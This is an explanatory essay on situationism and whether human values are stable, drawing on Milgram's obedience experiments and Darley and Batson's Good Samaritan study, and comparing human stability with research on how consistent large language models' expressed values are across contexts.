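# Situationism, the person–situation debate and the stability of human values

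## What it means for a person or a model to have stable values

The human–model contrast is the claim that people have stable values and large language models do not, or not in the same way. A large language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It learns from a huge quantity of text and answers in text. The usual argument is that a person lives one continuous life and remembers much of it, so something learned at twenty can still shape a decision at forty. A language model, by contrast, starts each conversation afresh and runs as many copies at once, each talking to a different person. On this view, a model has at most whatever values the current conversation brings out.

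In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to people and to models more than once. The models' scores varied more between sittings, and the team concluded that models lack the long-term stability of human personality. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that an agent with a character needs stakes of its own, a history that accumulates, and a self-model (a lasting organisation that makes certain experiences and commitments its own) to tie that history to persistent values. Regret, for example, refers to something one did, and courage grows out of repeated encounters with fear. In Zare's view, a stored log of old conversations does not amount to such a history unless past events change how the system evaluates and plans, rather than merely coming back as more text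 to read.

Comparing the stability of values in models and in people requires evidence about both, but writers on models often assume that people's values are stable. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its model Claude to have, acknowledges that Claude "can lack persistent memory, can run as multiple instances simultaneously". Anthropic still uses people as the standard of comparison, hoping that Claude's core identity will hold across different kinds of conversation "just as people can have the same fundamental nature" while adjusting their style. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) states a similar assumption, that a random conversation should not drastically change how most people answer a questionnaire about their values, but its experiments put only models through such conversations. If the assumption is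 wrong, a model whose answers shift may be about as stable as a person. There is some reason to doubt the assumption, since *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls or the noise of a lawnmower affected how people treated others.

The worry is much older than language models. Situationism is the view that features of the situation explain and predict behaviour better than broad traits do. W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* traces the argument among psychologists largely to Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. Philosophers took it up a generation later, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) credits this to Gilbert Harman's papers from 1999 onwards and John Doris's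 work, especially his 2002 book *Lack of Character*.

### Traits, values and situations

A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way, and people differ in how strongly they have it. Talkativeness and honesty are traits. A tendency that everybody had to the same degree would not be a trait, because it would not help tell people apart.

A value is a lasting view of what matters, meant to guide choices across many situations. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment on how talking to chatbots affects people's priorities, adds that a value's importance is relative to that of other values. It follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges nineteen values around a circle in four groups: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. Almost everyone values both security and freedom, but people differ over which should give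 way when they cannot have both. A values questionnaire is meant to measure that order of priority.

The same work distinguishes this lasting order from the values active in a particular judgement, which depend on context. A short conversation might change which values a person draws on that afternoon without changing the underlying order. A researcher who measured the person only once, straight after the conversation, could not tell whether a change was temporary or permanent.

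A person's traits can also conflict with their values. Someone may sincerely believe that generosity matters and still give very little away. Evidence that behaviour changes with circumstances therefore bears directly on traits but only indirectly on values.

A person's situation is the circumstances in which they act, such as who else is in the room, how much of a hurry they are in, and what somebody has just told them to do. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the context, which is all the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions and earlier conversation.

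### How a language model produces an answer

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) outlines two stages in training a model. The first, on a very large body of text, sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In the second, developers train the model further on example answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. This changes the same weights, so the preferences a developer instils are mixed in with the model's knowledge and skills rather than held in a separate layer. After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

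The model processes the whole context and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The program usually picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that the same query can therefore produce different responses on different runs.

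"Starts afresh" needs a qualification, because many chatbots now seem to remember their users. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) explains that the product stores notes outside the model and replays the relevant ones into the prompt. The earlier conversation does not change the weights, but the user is dealing with the whole product, which does not start afresh if it puts last month's notes back into the context. Lin therefore treats "remembers everything" and "remembers nothing" as two versions of the same mistake, and recommends finding out where a given product keeps its information and how it reuses it.

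A model's answers can vary because of random sampling or because the context changes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) compared the two, using over 1.2 million choices that five models made between pairs of options. Some pairs were countries (which has the more interesting culture, or which is more democratic) and others were outcomes of greater or lesser worth. The models answered each question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Changing the task altered the choices far more than rewording the question or changing the sampling temperature did.

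The models' broad ordering of outcomes across different subjects stayed the same when the task changed, but the rates at which they traded one outcome against another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, shifted by a factor of about 2.5 at the median. This is solid evidence for the half of the contrast that concerns models, though "unstable" is too blunt a word for what Trhlik and colleagues found. They tested no people, so we cannot tell from their figures whether the values expressed by a person who wrote the same news article and Reddit post would have shifted less.

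### Four things that go by the name of stability

Calling a person's values stable can mean that the person will give the same answer to the same question later. To test this, researchers give a group the same questionnaire twice, perhaps some weeks apart, and compute the test–retest correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of answers follow the same pattern. A model can be asked again a second later, in a new conversation with an identical context, and any difference between its answers then comes from random sampling.

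Rank-order stability is the degree to which people keep their order relative to one another over time. Kovač and colleagues illustrate it by asking whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does. If both become more traditional as they age but Jack stays ahead, rank-order stability is still perfect. A single model has no rank, so Kovač and colleagues instructed each model to play dozens of characters, some from Tolkien's fiction and some real people, and tested whether the characters kept their order when the topic of conversation changed. They treat whether Jack always values tradition above benevolence as a separate question, which can be tested with one respondent.

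Consistency across situations is a stricter requirement than repeating the same behavior in one situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Doris's distinction between the two with temperance. A temperate person repeatedly eats moderately at restaurants, which Doris calls stability. One also expects such a person to be moderate at home and at airports, in company and alone, and with drink as well as food, which he calls consistency. Psychologists usually measure cross-situational consistency by comparing people. Almost everybody talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, according to W. W. Norton's chapter, but the most talkative person at the party will probably also be the most talkative in the queue.

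Stable values can also mean resistance to pressure. A person with this kind of stability keeps to an answer or a standard when an order, a bribe or a persistent argument pushes the other way. Pressure is a kind of situation, but here we no longer compare the person with other people. We measure how far they move from the position they held without pressure. Anthropic has this sense in mind when it discusses users who try to alter Claude's character through role-play, hypothetical framings or persistence.

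A respondent can have one kind of stability and lack another. A clerk who always signs whatever the manager puts on the desk is perfectly repeatable but has no resistance. Comparisons between people and models can therefore mislead when they measure a different kind of stability in each. Kovač and colleagues measured models' stability across changes of conversation topic and compared it with people's stability across years of growing up. They acknowledge that this favours the models, since a change of topic is a far smaller disturbance than several years of life, and they draw conclusions only where a model still scores below the human figure.

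### Three people and some coins

A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of scores are related. If it is positive, people with high scores on one measure tend to have high scores on the other, and if it is negative, they tend to have low scores on the other. If it is near zero, one score is little use for predicting the other. Familiar relationships often have modest correlations. For example, temperatures are lower up a mountain, but the Norton chapter quotes a correlation of only −0.34 between a weather station's elevation and its average daily temperature.

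Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each receive ten coins and may give some to a stranger. They do this once when calm and once while someone urges them to keep the money. Here are two ways it might turn out.

| | Calm | Under pressure, case A | Under pressure, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Cleo | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Average | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Correlation with calm | | 1 | −0.5 |

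The calculation starts from each person's distance from the group average. Write x for a person's calm score, y for the same person's score under pressure, and x̄ and ȳ for the two averages. The correlation is then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where Σ means "add up over all three people". When calm, Ana, Ben and Cleo stand at 2, 0 and −2 from their average. In case A they stand at 2, 0 and −2 again, around a lower average. The products are 4, 0 and 4, which sum to 8; the squared distances sum to 8 on each occasion, so the bottom of the fraction is also 8, and r = 1. In case B the distances under pressure are −2, 2 and 0. The products sum to −4, the bottom of the fraction is still 8, and r = −0.5.

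In case A, everybody changes. Pressure halves what the group gives, which is a strong situational effect, yet anyone who had watched the three of them when calm could have predicted who would give most under pressure and who least. The same data can therefore show both a strong effect of the situation and strongly consistent differences between individuals. Case B shows neither. An experimenter who compared averages would report that pressure had no effect, although Ana went from the most generous of the three to the least.

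Whether the average or the correlation matters more depends on the purpose. The stranger hoping for coins cares about the average, because if it halves, the stranger gets half as much even when the correlation is 1. Somebody deciding which of the three to trust with money needs to know their order. Much of the concern about language models is like the stranger's, because a developer may put a single model in front of millions of people, and a drop in its standards matters even if every other model drops by as much.

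Striking results about the effects of situations are often shifts in an average. Shaw and colleagues placed short, morally irrelevant emotional passages, such as one about a foul smell, before moral choices. In cases with a clearly right answer, the unpleasant passages cut one small model's probability of choosing the moral action by over 30% on average. That is a large effect, but we can't tell from it whether the models that behaved best without the passages also behaved best with them.

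Many experiments could not show whether people kept the same rank order across situations, because they put one group through the calm condition and a different group through the pressured one. Calculating a correlation requires both scores from each participant. For example, if three people scored 8, 6 and 4 when calm, scores of 5, 3 and 1 under pressure would give a correlation of 1, while scores of 1, 3 and 5 would give −1. An experiment with separate groups could find the same averages in both cases, 6 when calm and 3 under pressure.

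## Milgram's obedience experiments

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are the most famous evidence for the power of situations. Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran them between August 1961 and May 1962, using the design just described, with a separate group of volunteers in each condition. He wanted to know how far ordinary people would go in hurting someone because an authority told them to, a question the Nazi genocide had raised for many psychologists of his generation. His experimenter ordered volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake but which Milgram took great trouble to make look real.

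### The procedure

Milgram (1963) reported the first version of the experiment in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*. He used a newspaper advertisement and letters to recruit 40 men aged 20 to 50 for what he called a study of memory and learning. They included postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers. Each man received $4.50 for coming and kept it whatever he did afterwards.

At the laboratory the volunteer met the experimenter, a stern man in a grey technician's coat, and a mild-mannered accountant of 47, who seemed to be another volunteer but worked for Milgram. The volunteer and the accountant drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who would be the learner. Both slips read "Teacher", so the real volunteer always got that part but thought it was by chance. The volunteer then watched the experimenter strap the accountant into a chair in the next room and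 attach an electrode to his wrist. The experimenter said that the shocks could be extremely painful but caused no permanent tissue damage.

The teacher sat at a panel of 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Labels above them went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only XXX. To make the machine convincing, the experimenter gave the teacher a real shock of 45 volts. The teacher then read out pairs of words and tested whether the learner remembered them. For every wrong answer he had to announce the voltage, press the switch and move one switch higher for the next mistake. The learner gave about three wrong answers for each right one.

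In this first version the learner made no sound until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. In most later versions the teacher also heard the learner's voice. Milgram writes in *The Perils of Obedience* that the learner grunted at 75 volts, complained loudly at 120, demanded at 150 to leave the experiment, gave an agonised scream at 285 and went quiet soon after.

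When a teacher balked, the experimenter had four replies, which he always used in the same order. He first said "Please continue", then that the experiment required it, then that it was absolutely essential, and finally "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended. Milgram counted teachers as obedient only if they went up to 450 volts.

Of the 40 men, 26 (65%) continued to the last switch. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five of the 14 who refused to continue stopped right after the learner first pounded on the wall, and the other nine stopped within the next five switches. The men could keep their payment even if they quit. Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to predict the result, and on average they expected 1.2% of people to reach the end.

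### Twenty-three versions

Milgram then varied the arrangement, usually with 40 new people each time and sometimes with 20. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked the results of all 23 versions against the handwritten data sheets in Yale's archive. The table shows some of their counts.

| What was different | Reached 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switches; the participant only reads out the words | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
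| Two fellow teachers urge the participant to obey | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
| First version: learner in the next room, pounding only | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| All the teachers are women | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner in the next room, with audible protests | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
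| Experimenter leaves the room and is available only by telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two experimenters give conflicting orders | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Learner is the participant's friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

The learner's cries had almost no effect on obedience, but his physical presence reduced it. Obedience fell to 40% when he sat in the same room as the participant and to 30% when the participant had to touch him. It fell further when the experimenter left the room, and further still when two other teachers, both working for Milgram, refused to continue.

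Accounts differ on how many participants reached 450 volts in the version with two experimenters. A Scientific American article on the variations reports none, whereas Haslam and colleagues count four of 20. The first of the session's two parts ended at 150 volts, so Haslam and colleagues took their figure from the second. In another version, the learner asked for the shocks to continue but the experimenter said to stop, and all 20 participants stopped.

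The 65% figure alone does not favour situations over traits, because it could mean that readiness to obey is a trait two in three people have. The spread from 2.5% to 92.5% across versions of the experiment is much harder to explain that way, so it matters more to a situationist than the 65% figure does. Milgram did not pick gentler people for the version in which two other teachers rebelled, yet only four of 40 participants went on after seeing them refuse. If two thirds of the adults around New Haven would obey an authority in any setting, far more should have continued. The obvious explanation is the other teachers' refusal, which was the one thing Milgram had changed.

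The headline figure of 65% also depends on choices Milgram made in advance. He refined the procedure until it produced a high rate of compliance, according to historical research reviewed in *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), a critique of how social psychologists have portrayed human nature. Across the 21 versions in which going to 450 volts meant obeying the experimenter, Haslam and colleagues found that fewer than half of participants did so (323 of 740, or 43.6%). Neither figure is a general rate of human obedience, because a different choice of versions would have produced a different result.

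Some of the differences in the table could be due to chance. Milgram repeated the version in which the learner mentions heart trouble, using different actors. With the first pair of actors 26 of 40 people obeyed, and with the second pair 20 of 40. That is a gap of 15 percentage points with the same script, so a similar gap between two other versions proves little. The drop from 62.5% to 10% when fellow teachers rebelled is far too large to attribute to chance.

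Haslam and colleagues coded each version for 14 features and estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Eight had a reliable effect. The strongest was whether the experimenter explicitly ordered higher shocks, followed by whether fellow teachers rebelled. The prestige of the setting had no reliable effect, although textbooks often say it does, citing the version Milgram ran in a dingy office in the industrial town of Bridgeport, where 47.5% obeyed.

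Together, these features only partly predicted who went to 450 volts, with a Nagelkerke's R² of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. In each of the 21 versions, some people obeyed and others refused under the same instructions. Psychologists have since converted Milgram's effects into correlations to compare them with the effects of traits.

### Later replications

Concern for participants' wellbeing has kept researchers from repeating Milgram's full procedure. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, therefore ended the session at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. In the version of the experiment that Burger copied, 79% of the people who went past that point had continued to the end, so he could estimate what his own 70 participants would have done. In his basic condition, 70% were willing to go on, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's, according to The Psychologist. If 79% of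 those willing to go on had reached 450 volts, the overall rate would have been about 55%, against Milgram's 65%. This is an extrapolation, since none of Burger's participants had to decide whether to continue after the learner screamed or went silent for a long time.

In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) used Burger's shortened procedure with 80 adults, half of them women. The highest switch available was the tenth, and 90% pressed it. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, Grzyb and Doliński (2017) told some participants that they would swap places with the learner afterwards, which gave them a selfish reason to be gentle. These participants obeyed as much as the others. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) describes a replication in which people followed harmful orders from a woman as readily as from a man.

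High obedience up to 150 volts has held up well, in two countries and more than forty years later. These newer studies give less support to the effects of changing the situation. Burger also tested a version in which the participant first saw someone else refuse, and expected obedience to drop. As Miller points out in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)*, it did not drop significantly, although rebellious colleagues had produced one of the largest effects in Milgram's series. This may be because Burger's participants saw one person refuse and Milgram's saw two, but then the effect depends on a fairly small detail. The threat of swapping places and the experimenter's sex made no difference either. These results are a real weakness for the situationist argument, which depends more on how much obedience varies between situations than on how high it is.

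### Did the participants believe it?

If participants guessed that the shocks were fake, pressing the switch was not evidence of anything sinister. Gina Perry, a journalist and psychologist who spent four years on the Yale archive, thinks many did guess. Milgram said 75% of participants believed the shocks were real, but Perry puts the share at about half, according to Gizmodo's *How many people really went through with the Milgram Experiment*.

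Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, analysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, which compared the shocks given by people who fully believed the learner was in pain with those given by everyone else. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, the full believers stopped at a lower level on average. In an interview for PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019), Perry said believers were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter. The article also describes an earlier analysis of 91 conversations recorded straight after the sessions, in which most of the obedient participants explained that they had not thought the learner was coming to any real harm.

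Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024), in *True believers*, reply that widespread disbelief fits badly with how participants behaved and what they said about it. Doris has a stake in the answer because his philosophical case against character relies on Milgram. The three also write in Scientific American that when Milgram revealed the deception and asked participants whether they had believed in the shocks, they overwhelmingly said yes. Part of the disagreement is about how to classify people who had some doubts but mostly believed, who are grouped with the sceptics in Murata's comparison.

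Both sides of the dispute over whether participants believed the shocks were real rely on what participants said afterwards. Those who had gone to 450 volts had a good reason to say they never believed it, and anyone who learned he had been fooled may have preferred to say he had suspected something. These motives would make doubt look more common than it was, and would link doubt to obedience even if doubt had not affected obedience. Participants' visible distress seems better evidence of belief, but it isn't conclusive. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, had people give shocks to a computer-generated woman. The participants knew she was not real, but those who could see and hear her still tended to react, in their behaviour and their bodies, as if she were.

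Doubt probably raised the obedience rate. It explains the differences between Milgram's versions only if people doubted more in some than in others. That is possible, and Haslam and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure it. They add that, according to Milgram's notes, participants found some versions hard to take seriously.

Later researchers have tried to remove the problem. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, Caspar (2021) recruited volunteers in pairs and repeatedly ordered one to give the other a real, mildly painful shock. The two then swapped roles. The experiment had no cover story for participants to see through, but giving a mild shock to someone who has agreed to it is a much smaller wrong than the one Milgram staged.

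### Departures from the script

Haslam and colleagues note that, on tape recordings, the experimenter often went beyond the four standard replies. This does not support explaining obedience by character, because stronger pressure is still part of the situation. But 65% is not simply the proportion of people who give way to four fixed sentences, and uneven pressure could have produced part of the difference between versions of the experiment.

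David Kaposi, a psychologist at the Open University, went through the tapes of 140 sessions to see how the experimenter got people to continue. In *‘Please continue’*, he reports that the politest reply was by far the most common and nearly always worked. When the experimenter argued, people tended to leave at once.

Kaposi and his colleague David Sumeghy have since studied how closely participants kept to the rules. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes their analysis of 136 recordings from four versions close to the standard one. For each shock, the teacher had to complete five steps: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. None of the participants who went to 450 volts completed all five steps for every shock. They broke the rules in 48.4% of their shock sequences,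 compared with 30.6% for participants who eventually refused, counting only the sequences before they refused.

The most common violation by obedient participants was to read the next question while the learner was still screaming. He could not hear the question, so he was bound to get another shock. Robbins reports in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* that obedient participants did this in 28.7% of the sequences with a protest and disobedient ones in 9.4%. Obedient participants did it more often in every sequence in which the learner protested, so the difference is not just a result of their staying for the later, more harrowing part of the session.

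Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the learning experiment had broken down, so obedient participants were no longer hurting someone for the sake of orderly science. The experimenter rarely corrected them, and they may have taken his silence as permission. Robbins compares this to a language model's context, because the printed instructions stayed on the desk but the latest events in the room mattered more. But the tapes cannot show why participants skipped steps. Someone who talked over a scream may have stopped caring about the experiment, or may have been desperate to finish it.

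### Obedience or a shared cause?

Milgram explained obedience by an "agentic state", in which people stop seeing themselves as responsible and become instruments of someone else's will. He adopted this explanation about ten years after the experiments, according to *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (2018). Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue instead that people take part in cruelty when they identify with an authority who presents it as virtuous, which in Milgram's laboratory meant presenting it as serving science.

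The fourth reply, which told participants they had no choice, is one of their main pieces of evidence. It is the only reply that is plainly an order, and Robbins reports their observation that nobody who heard it continued. People did go on when the experimenter appealed to the needs of the experiment. Scientific American's *Rethinking the infamous Milgram experiment in authoritarian times* quotes one man who answered that he had come of his own free will to help with research, and would not hurt somebody to do it. But the experimenter used the fourth reply only on people who had just resisted the first three. They were already the most determined to stop, and might have refused whatever he said next.

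Kaposi's tapes also fit this explanation rather poorly. He found that the experimenter made almost no attempt to inspire anyone, and people devoted to the science would presumably have taken more care to let the learner hear the questions. *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms* (2026), a direct test of the idea, concludes that identification with the experimenter does not by itself explain disobedience. Commitment to science was probably one reason among several. Milgram's list of reasons included the feeling of having made a promise, the lack of time to think and uncertainty about what a psychologist may properly ask.

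### What happened to their values

Milgram thought that participants were often "acting against their own values". Many sweated, trembled, stuttered or dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen of the first 40 had fits of nervous laughter, and several took pains to explain afterwards that they had not enjoyed hurting the man. One businessman arrived smiling and confident and was close to collapse within 20 minutes. He pushed his fist into his forehead and muttered that they should stop, but he obeyed to the end.

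Participants also protested while they obeyed. According to The Psychologist, the sociologist Matthew Hollander transcribed recordings of 117 participants and looked for acts of resistance by all of them, including those who finished. Milgram saw some men argue all the way to 450 volts and others press every switch calmly, but a score based only on the last switch pressed is the same for both.

When participants chose the shock level themselves, only one in 40 chose the highest level, which is good evidence that few participants wanted to hurt anyone. These were different people from the ones who obeyed in the standard version, but they came from the same population, and there is no reason to think they were kinder.

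The obedient participants may have cared more about the learner than about the experiment but failed to act on it. Or they may have discovered, unhappily, that they put helping the experimenter first when the two conflicted. Milgram's own account fits either description, since he saw a conflict between two deeply rooted tendencies, one against harming people and one towards obeying legitimate authority. The participants' distress also fits either, because people can feel terrible about giving up something they value less than the alternative.

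The first description fits the other evidence better. Obedience fell from 62.5% to 22.5% when the experimenter was out of the room. His absence should have made little difference if participants had really ranked the advance of science above a stranger's pain, because the research was equally worthwhile without him there. Many of those who obeyed also called what they were doing stupid and senseless, which people would be unlikely to say about a cause they put first. They seem to have kept their values but acted against them under the pressure of the moment.

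So a person can keep the same values and still act against them under pressure. Most of the participants would surely have said, if asked the day before, that it is wrong to hurt a man who begs to be let out, and most would probably have said so again the day after. The experiment cannot confirm this, because Milgram questioned participants only after the session. It gives no reason to think that an hour in the laboratory changed their values, but it gives strong reason to doubt that their stated values would have predicted what they did.

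### Who refused

People in the same version of the experiment behaved differently, so something about them presumably mattered. To find out what, Laurent Bègue and colleagues (2015) studied people who had taken part in a French version staged as a television game show. Eight months later, they telephoned 66 participants and gave them a personality questionnaire, presented as an unrelated opinion poll. The more conscientious and agreeable participants had given stronger shocks, while those further to the political left had given weaker ones.

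These results challenge the view that decent behaviour comes from a generally good character. Agreeable people are considerate, but they also dislike conflict, and refusing meant confronting the person in charge. The finding about conscientiousness is harder to reconcile with the Yale tapes, in which the people who later refused had followed the procedure more carefully than those who obeyed. Both findings may be right, because 66 people is a small sample and a questionnaire about being organised and dependable does not measure how accurately someone reads out word pairs while a man screams.

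Other studies suggest that personality plays some part. Burger found some evidence that empathy and a desire for control affected how people responded. In the 2026 test of identification with the experimenter, disobedience was related to how responsible people felt, how much they valued respect for authority, and right-wing authoritarianism, a readiness to submit to established authorities and be hard on those who defy them. These analyses were exploratory, looking for relationships the researchers had not predicted, so they need repeating. Sex made little difference. Of 40 women, 26 went to 450 volts, as many as in the first group of men.

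Milgram put each participant through only one version, so nobody knows whether the 12 people who forced the learner's hand onto the plate would also have obeyed with the learner in the next room, as 26 participants did, or whether those who refused in one version would have refused in the other. Like the drop in what Ana, Ben and Cleo gave on average, the fall from 65% to 30% does not show how consistent each person is. Milgram could not easily have tested the same person twice, because anyone who had been through the experiment once knew that the shocks were fake. Caspar's procedure avoids this problem because the shocks are real. Each participant also receives many orders, so an experimenter could use it to observe the same person in several situations.

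## The Good Samaritan study and other experiments on helping

In Milgram's experiment, the experimenter stood in the room and told people to go on hurting someone. Situationists rely at least as heavily on experiments with much milder influences, such as running a few minutes late. In *Moral Character, Moral Behavior*, a chapter of *Lack of Character*, Doris argues that the milder cases are more unsettling. People expect torture or terror to change how someone acts. But if a trivial circumstance decides whether someone stops for a stranger in trouble, it is hard to see how a firmly compassionate character could be influencing the decision.

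In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, the Princeton psychologists Darley and Batson (1973) based an experiment on the biblical parable of the Good Samaritan. In the parable, a priest and a Levite (a temple official) walk past a man whom robbers have left half dead, and a Samaritan, a religious outcast, stops to look after him. Darley and Batson imagined the priest and the Levite as busy men, in a hurry and thinking about religion. They wanted to know whether either of these affects who stops.

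### The man in the alley

At Princeton Theological Seminary, 67 students filled in questionnaires about their religion. The researchers reached 47 of them by telephone for the main experiment, then dropped four who had become suspicious and three whose sessions had gone wrong, which left 40.

Each student came alone, on one of three days in December 1970, and prepared a three-to-five-minute talk. Some had to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan and others about which jobs suit seminary graduates. An assistant then said space was short and sent the student to record the talk in the building next door. He told some students that they had a few minutes to spare, some that the people next door were ready for them, and some that they were already late.

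The route led through an alley, where a man working for the researchers sat slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed. He coughed twice and groaned as the student went by. If the student stopped, the man said he had a respiratory condition, had just taken a pill and would be fine after a rest.

The man did not know what the assistant had told each student. He scored their reactions from 0 to 5:

- 0: did not notice that he might need help
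- 1: noticed but offered nothing
- 2: helped indirectly, for example by telling someone in the next building
- 3: stopped and asked whether he needed help
- 4: insisted on taking him indoors
- 5: refused to leave him, or insisted on taking him somewhere else, such as for coffee

Sixteen students scored 2 or more, which Darley and Batson counted as helping. The share was 63% among students with time to spare, 45% among those who were on time and 10% among those who were late. The paper does not print the size of each group, but its percentages and average scores fit these numbers:

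| | Time to spare | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk on the parable | 5 students, average score 3.8 | 10 students, average 2.0 | 4 students, average 1.0 |
| Talk on jobs | 3 students, average 1.7 | 12 students, average 1.7 | 6 students, average 0.5 |
| Helped, both talks together | 5 of 8 | 10 of 22 | 1 of 10 |

In all, 16 of the 40 students helped. The middle group is large because of a mistake in the random assignment, which Darley and Batson mention in a footnote.

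The famous 10% represents one student out of ten. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The difference between the late students and everybody else (1 of 10 against 15 of 30) is significant by this standard, but it would not have been if a second late student had helped. One helper in ten is also reasonably compatible with any true rate from below 1% to about 45%. Average helping scores fell as hurry increased, from 3.0 to 1.8 to 0.7, and that difference was significant too. Hurry probably reduced helping, but a sample of 40 is too small to tell by how much.

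Nobody seems to have repeated the hurry experiment directly. FORRT's *Studies published in the 1970s*, a page in an online atlas of replications, covers 64 studies and has no entry for it. The atlas is far from complete, so a replication may exist. The psychologist Jim Clark (2012) asked on a mailing list for psychology teachers whether anyone had replicated the experiment, after a colleague found the original paper weaker than its fame suggested.

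In the closest large project, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*, many laboratories tried to repeat a 2012 finding that people cooperate more when they have to decide quickly. If anything, that finding is the opposite of the seminary study's. About 65% of participants failed to keep to the time limits, and the outcome depended on whether the analysis included them. Deciding quickly whether to cooperate is also rather different from walking past a sick man because somebody is waiting, so we can learn little about the seminarians from the project.

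The hurry effect still became a textbook example, and psychologists later expressed it as a correlation, as they did with Milgram's effects. Pietromonaco and Nisbett (1982), in *Swimming Upstream against the Fundamental Attribution Error*, had people read about the study and then predict who would help in similar situations. They generalised from it only weakly. The paper's title implies that this was a mistake, but some reluctance seems sensible given that the crucial group had one helper and there was no replication.

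### Did the parable make a difference?

Popular accounts often simplify the experiment. Stanford SPARQ's *Take Time to Be a Good Samaritan*, for example, describes all 67 students as preparing to speak on the parable, in two conditions, but 67 is the number who filled in the first questionnaire. Fewer than half of the 40 students in the results had the parable as their topic, and only four of those were also late. Darley and Batson write that "on several occasions" a student on his way to speak about the Good Samaritan stepped over the victim, but this can describe only a handful of people.

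The researchers themselves made a more important error by concluding that thinking about the parable did not increase helping, and later writers repeated it. *Who helps the samaritan*, an experiment in which Christian students read kindly verses attributed to the Bible or to American statesmen, cites the seminary study as evidence that religious thoughts do not make people more helpful. Yet in the seminary study, 10 of the 19 students who were to talk about the parable helped (53%), compared with 6 of the 21 who were to talk about jobs (29%). The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily have missed a real effect.

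The psychologist Anthony Greenwald made this objection in a 1975 comment on the "no effect" conclusion. He reanalysed the results with Bayesian methods, which measure how far data should shift belief between competing hypotheses. By his analysis, the results should have made readers more confident that the parable increases helping.

The counts are only weak evidence that the parable had an effect. They are about 3.4 times as probable if the true rates were 53% and 29% as if both were 40%, and this is the comparison most favourable to the parable. A reader who began undecided between these two possibilities would end up about 77% sure of an effect. Clark's calculation from the 0-to-5 scores is similarly inconclusive, since chance would produce a difference that large about 11% of the time.

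The two groups also differed in how hurried they were. Of the students given the parable, five had time to spare and four were late. Of those given the other topic, three had time to spare and six were late. If only hurry had mattered, one would expect about 42% of the first group and 38% of the second to help. That explains roughly 5 of the 24 percentage points between them, and the rest may be due to the parable or to chance.

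Among students who had time to spare, those assigned to talk about the parable had by far the highest average helping score of any group, although there were only five of them. Reminding people of a value may well have helped when they weren't in a hurry. These results fit badly with the usual moral of the study, that people can have an ideal in the front of their minds and ignore it minutes later.

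### Religion and kinds of help

The questionnaires distinguished between treating religion as a means to other things (such as social standing), as an end in itself, and as a quest, a continuing search for meaning. None of the three predicted who would help.

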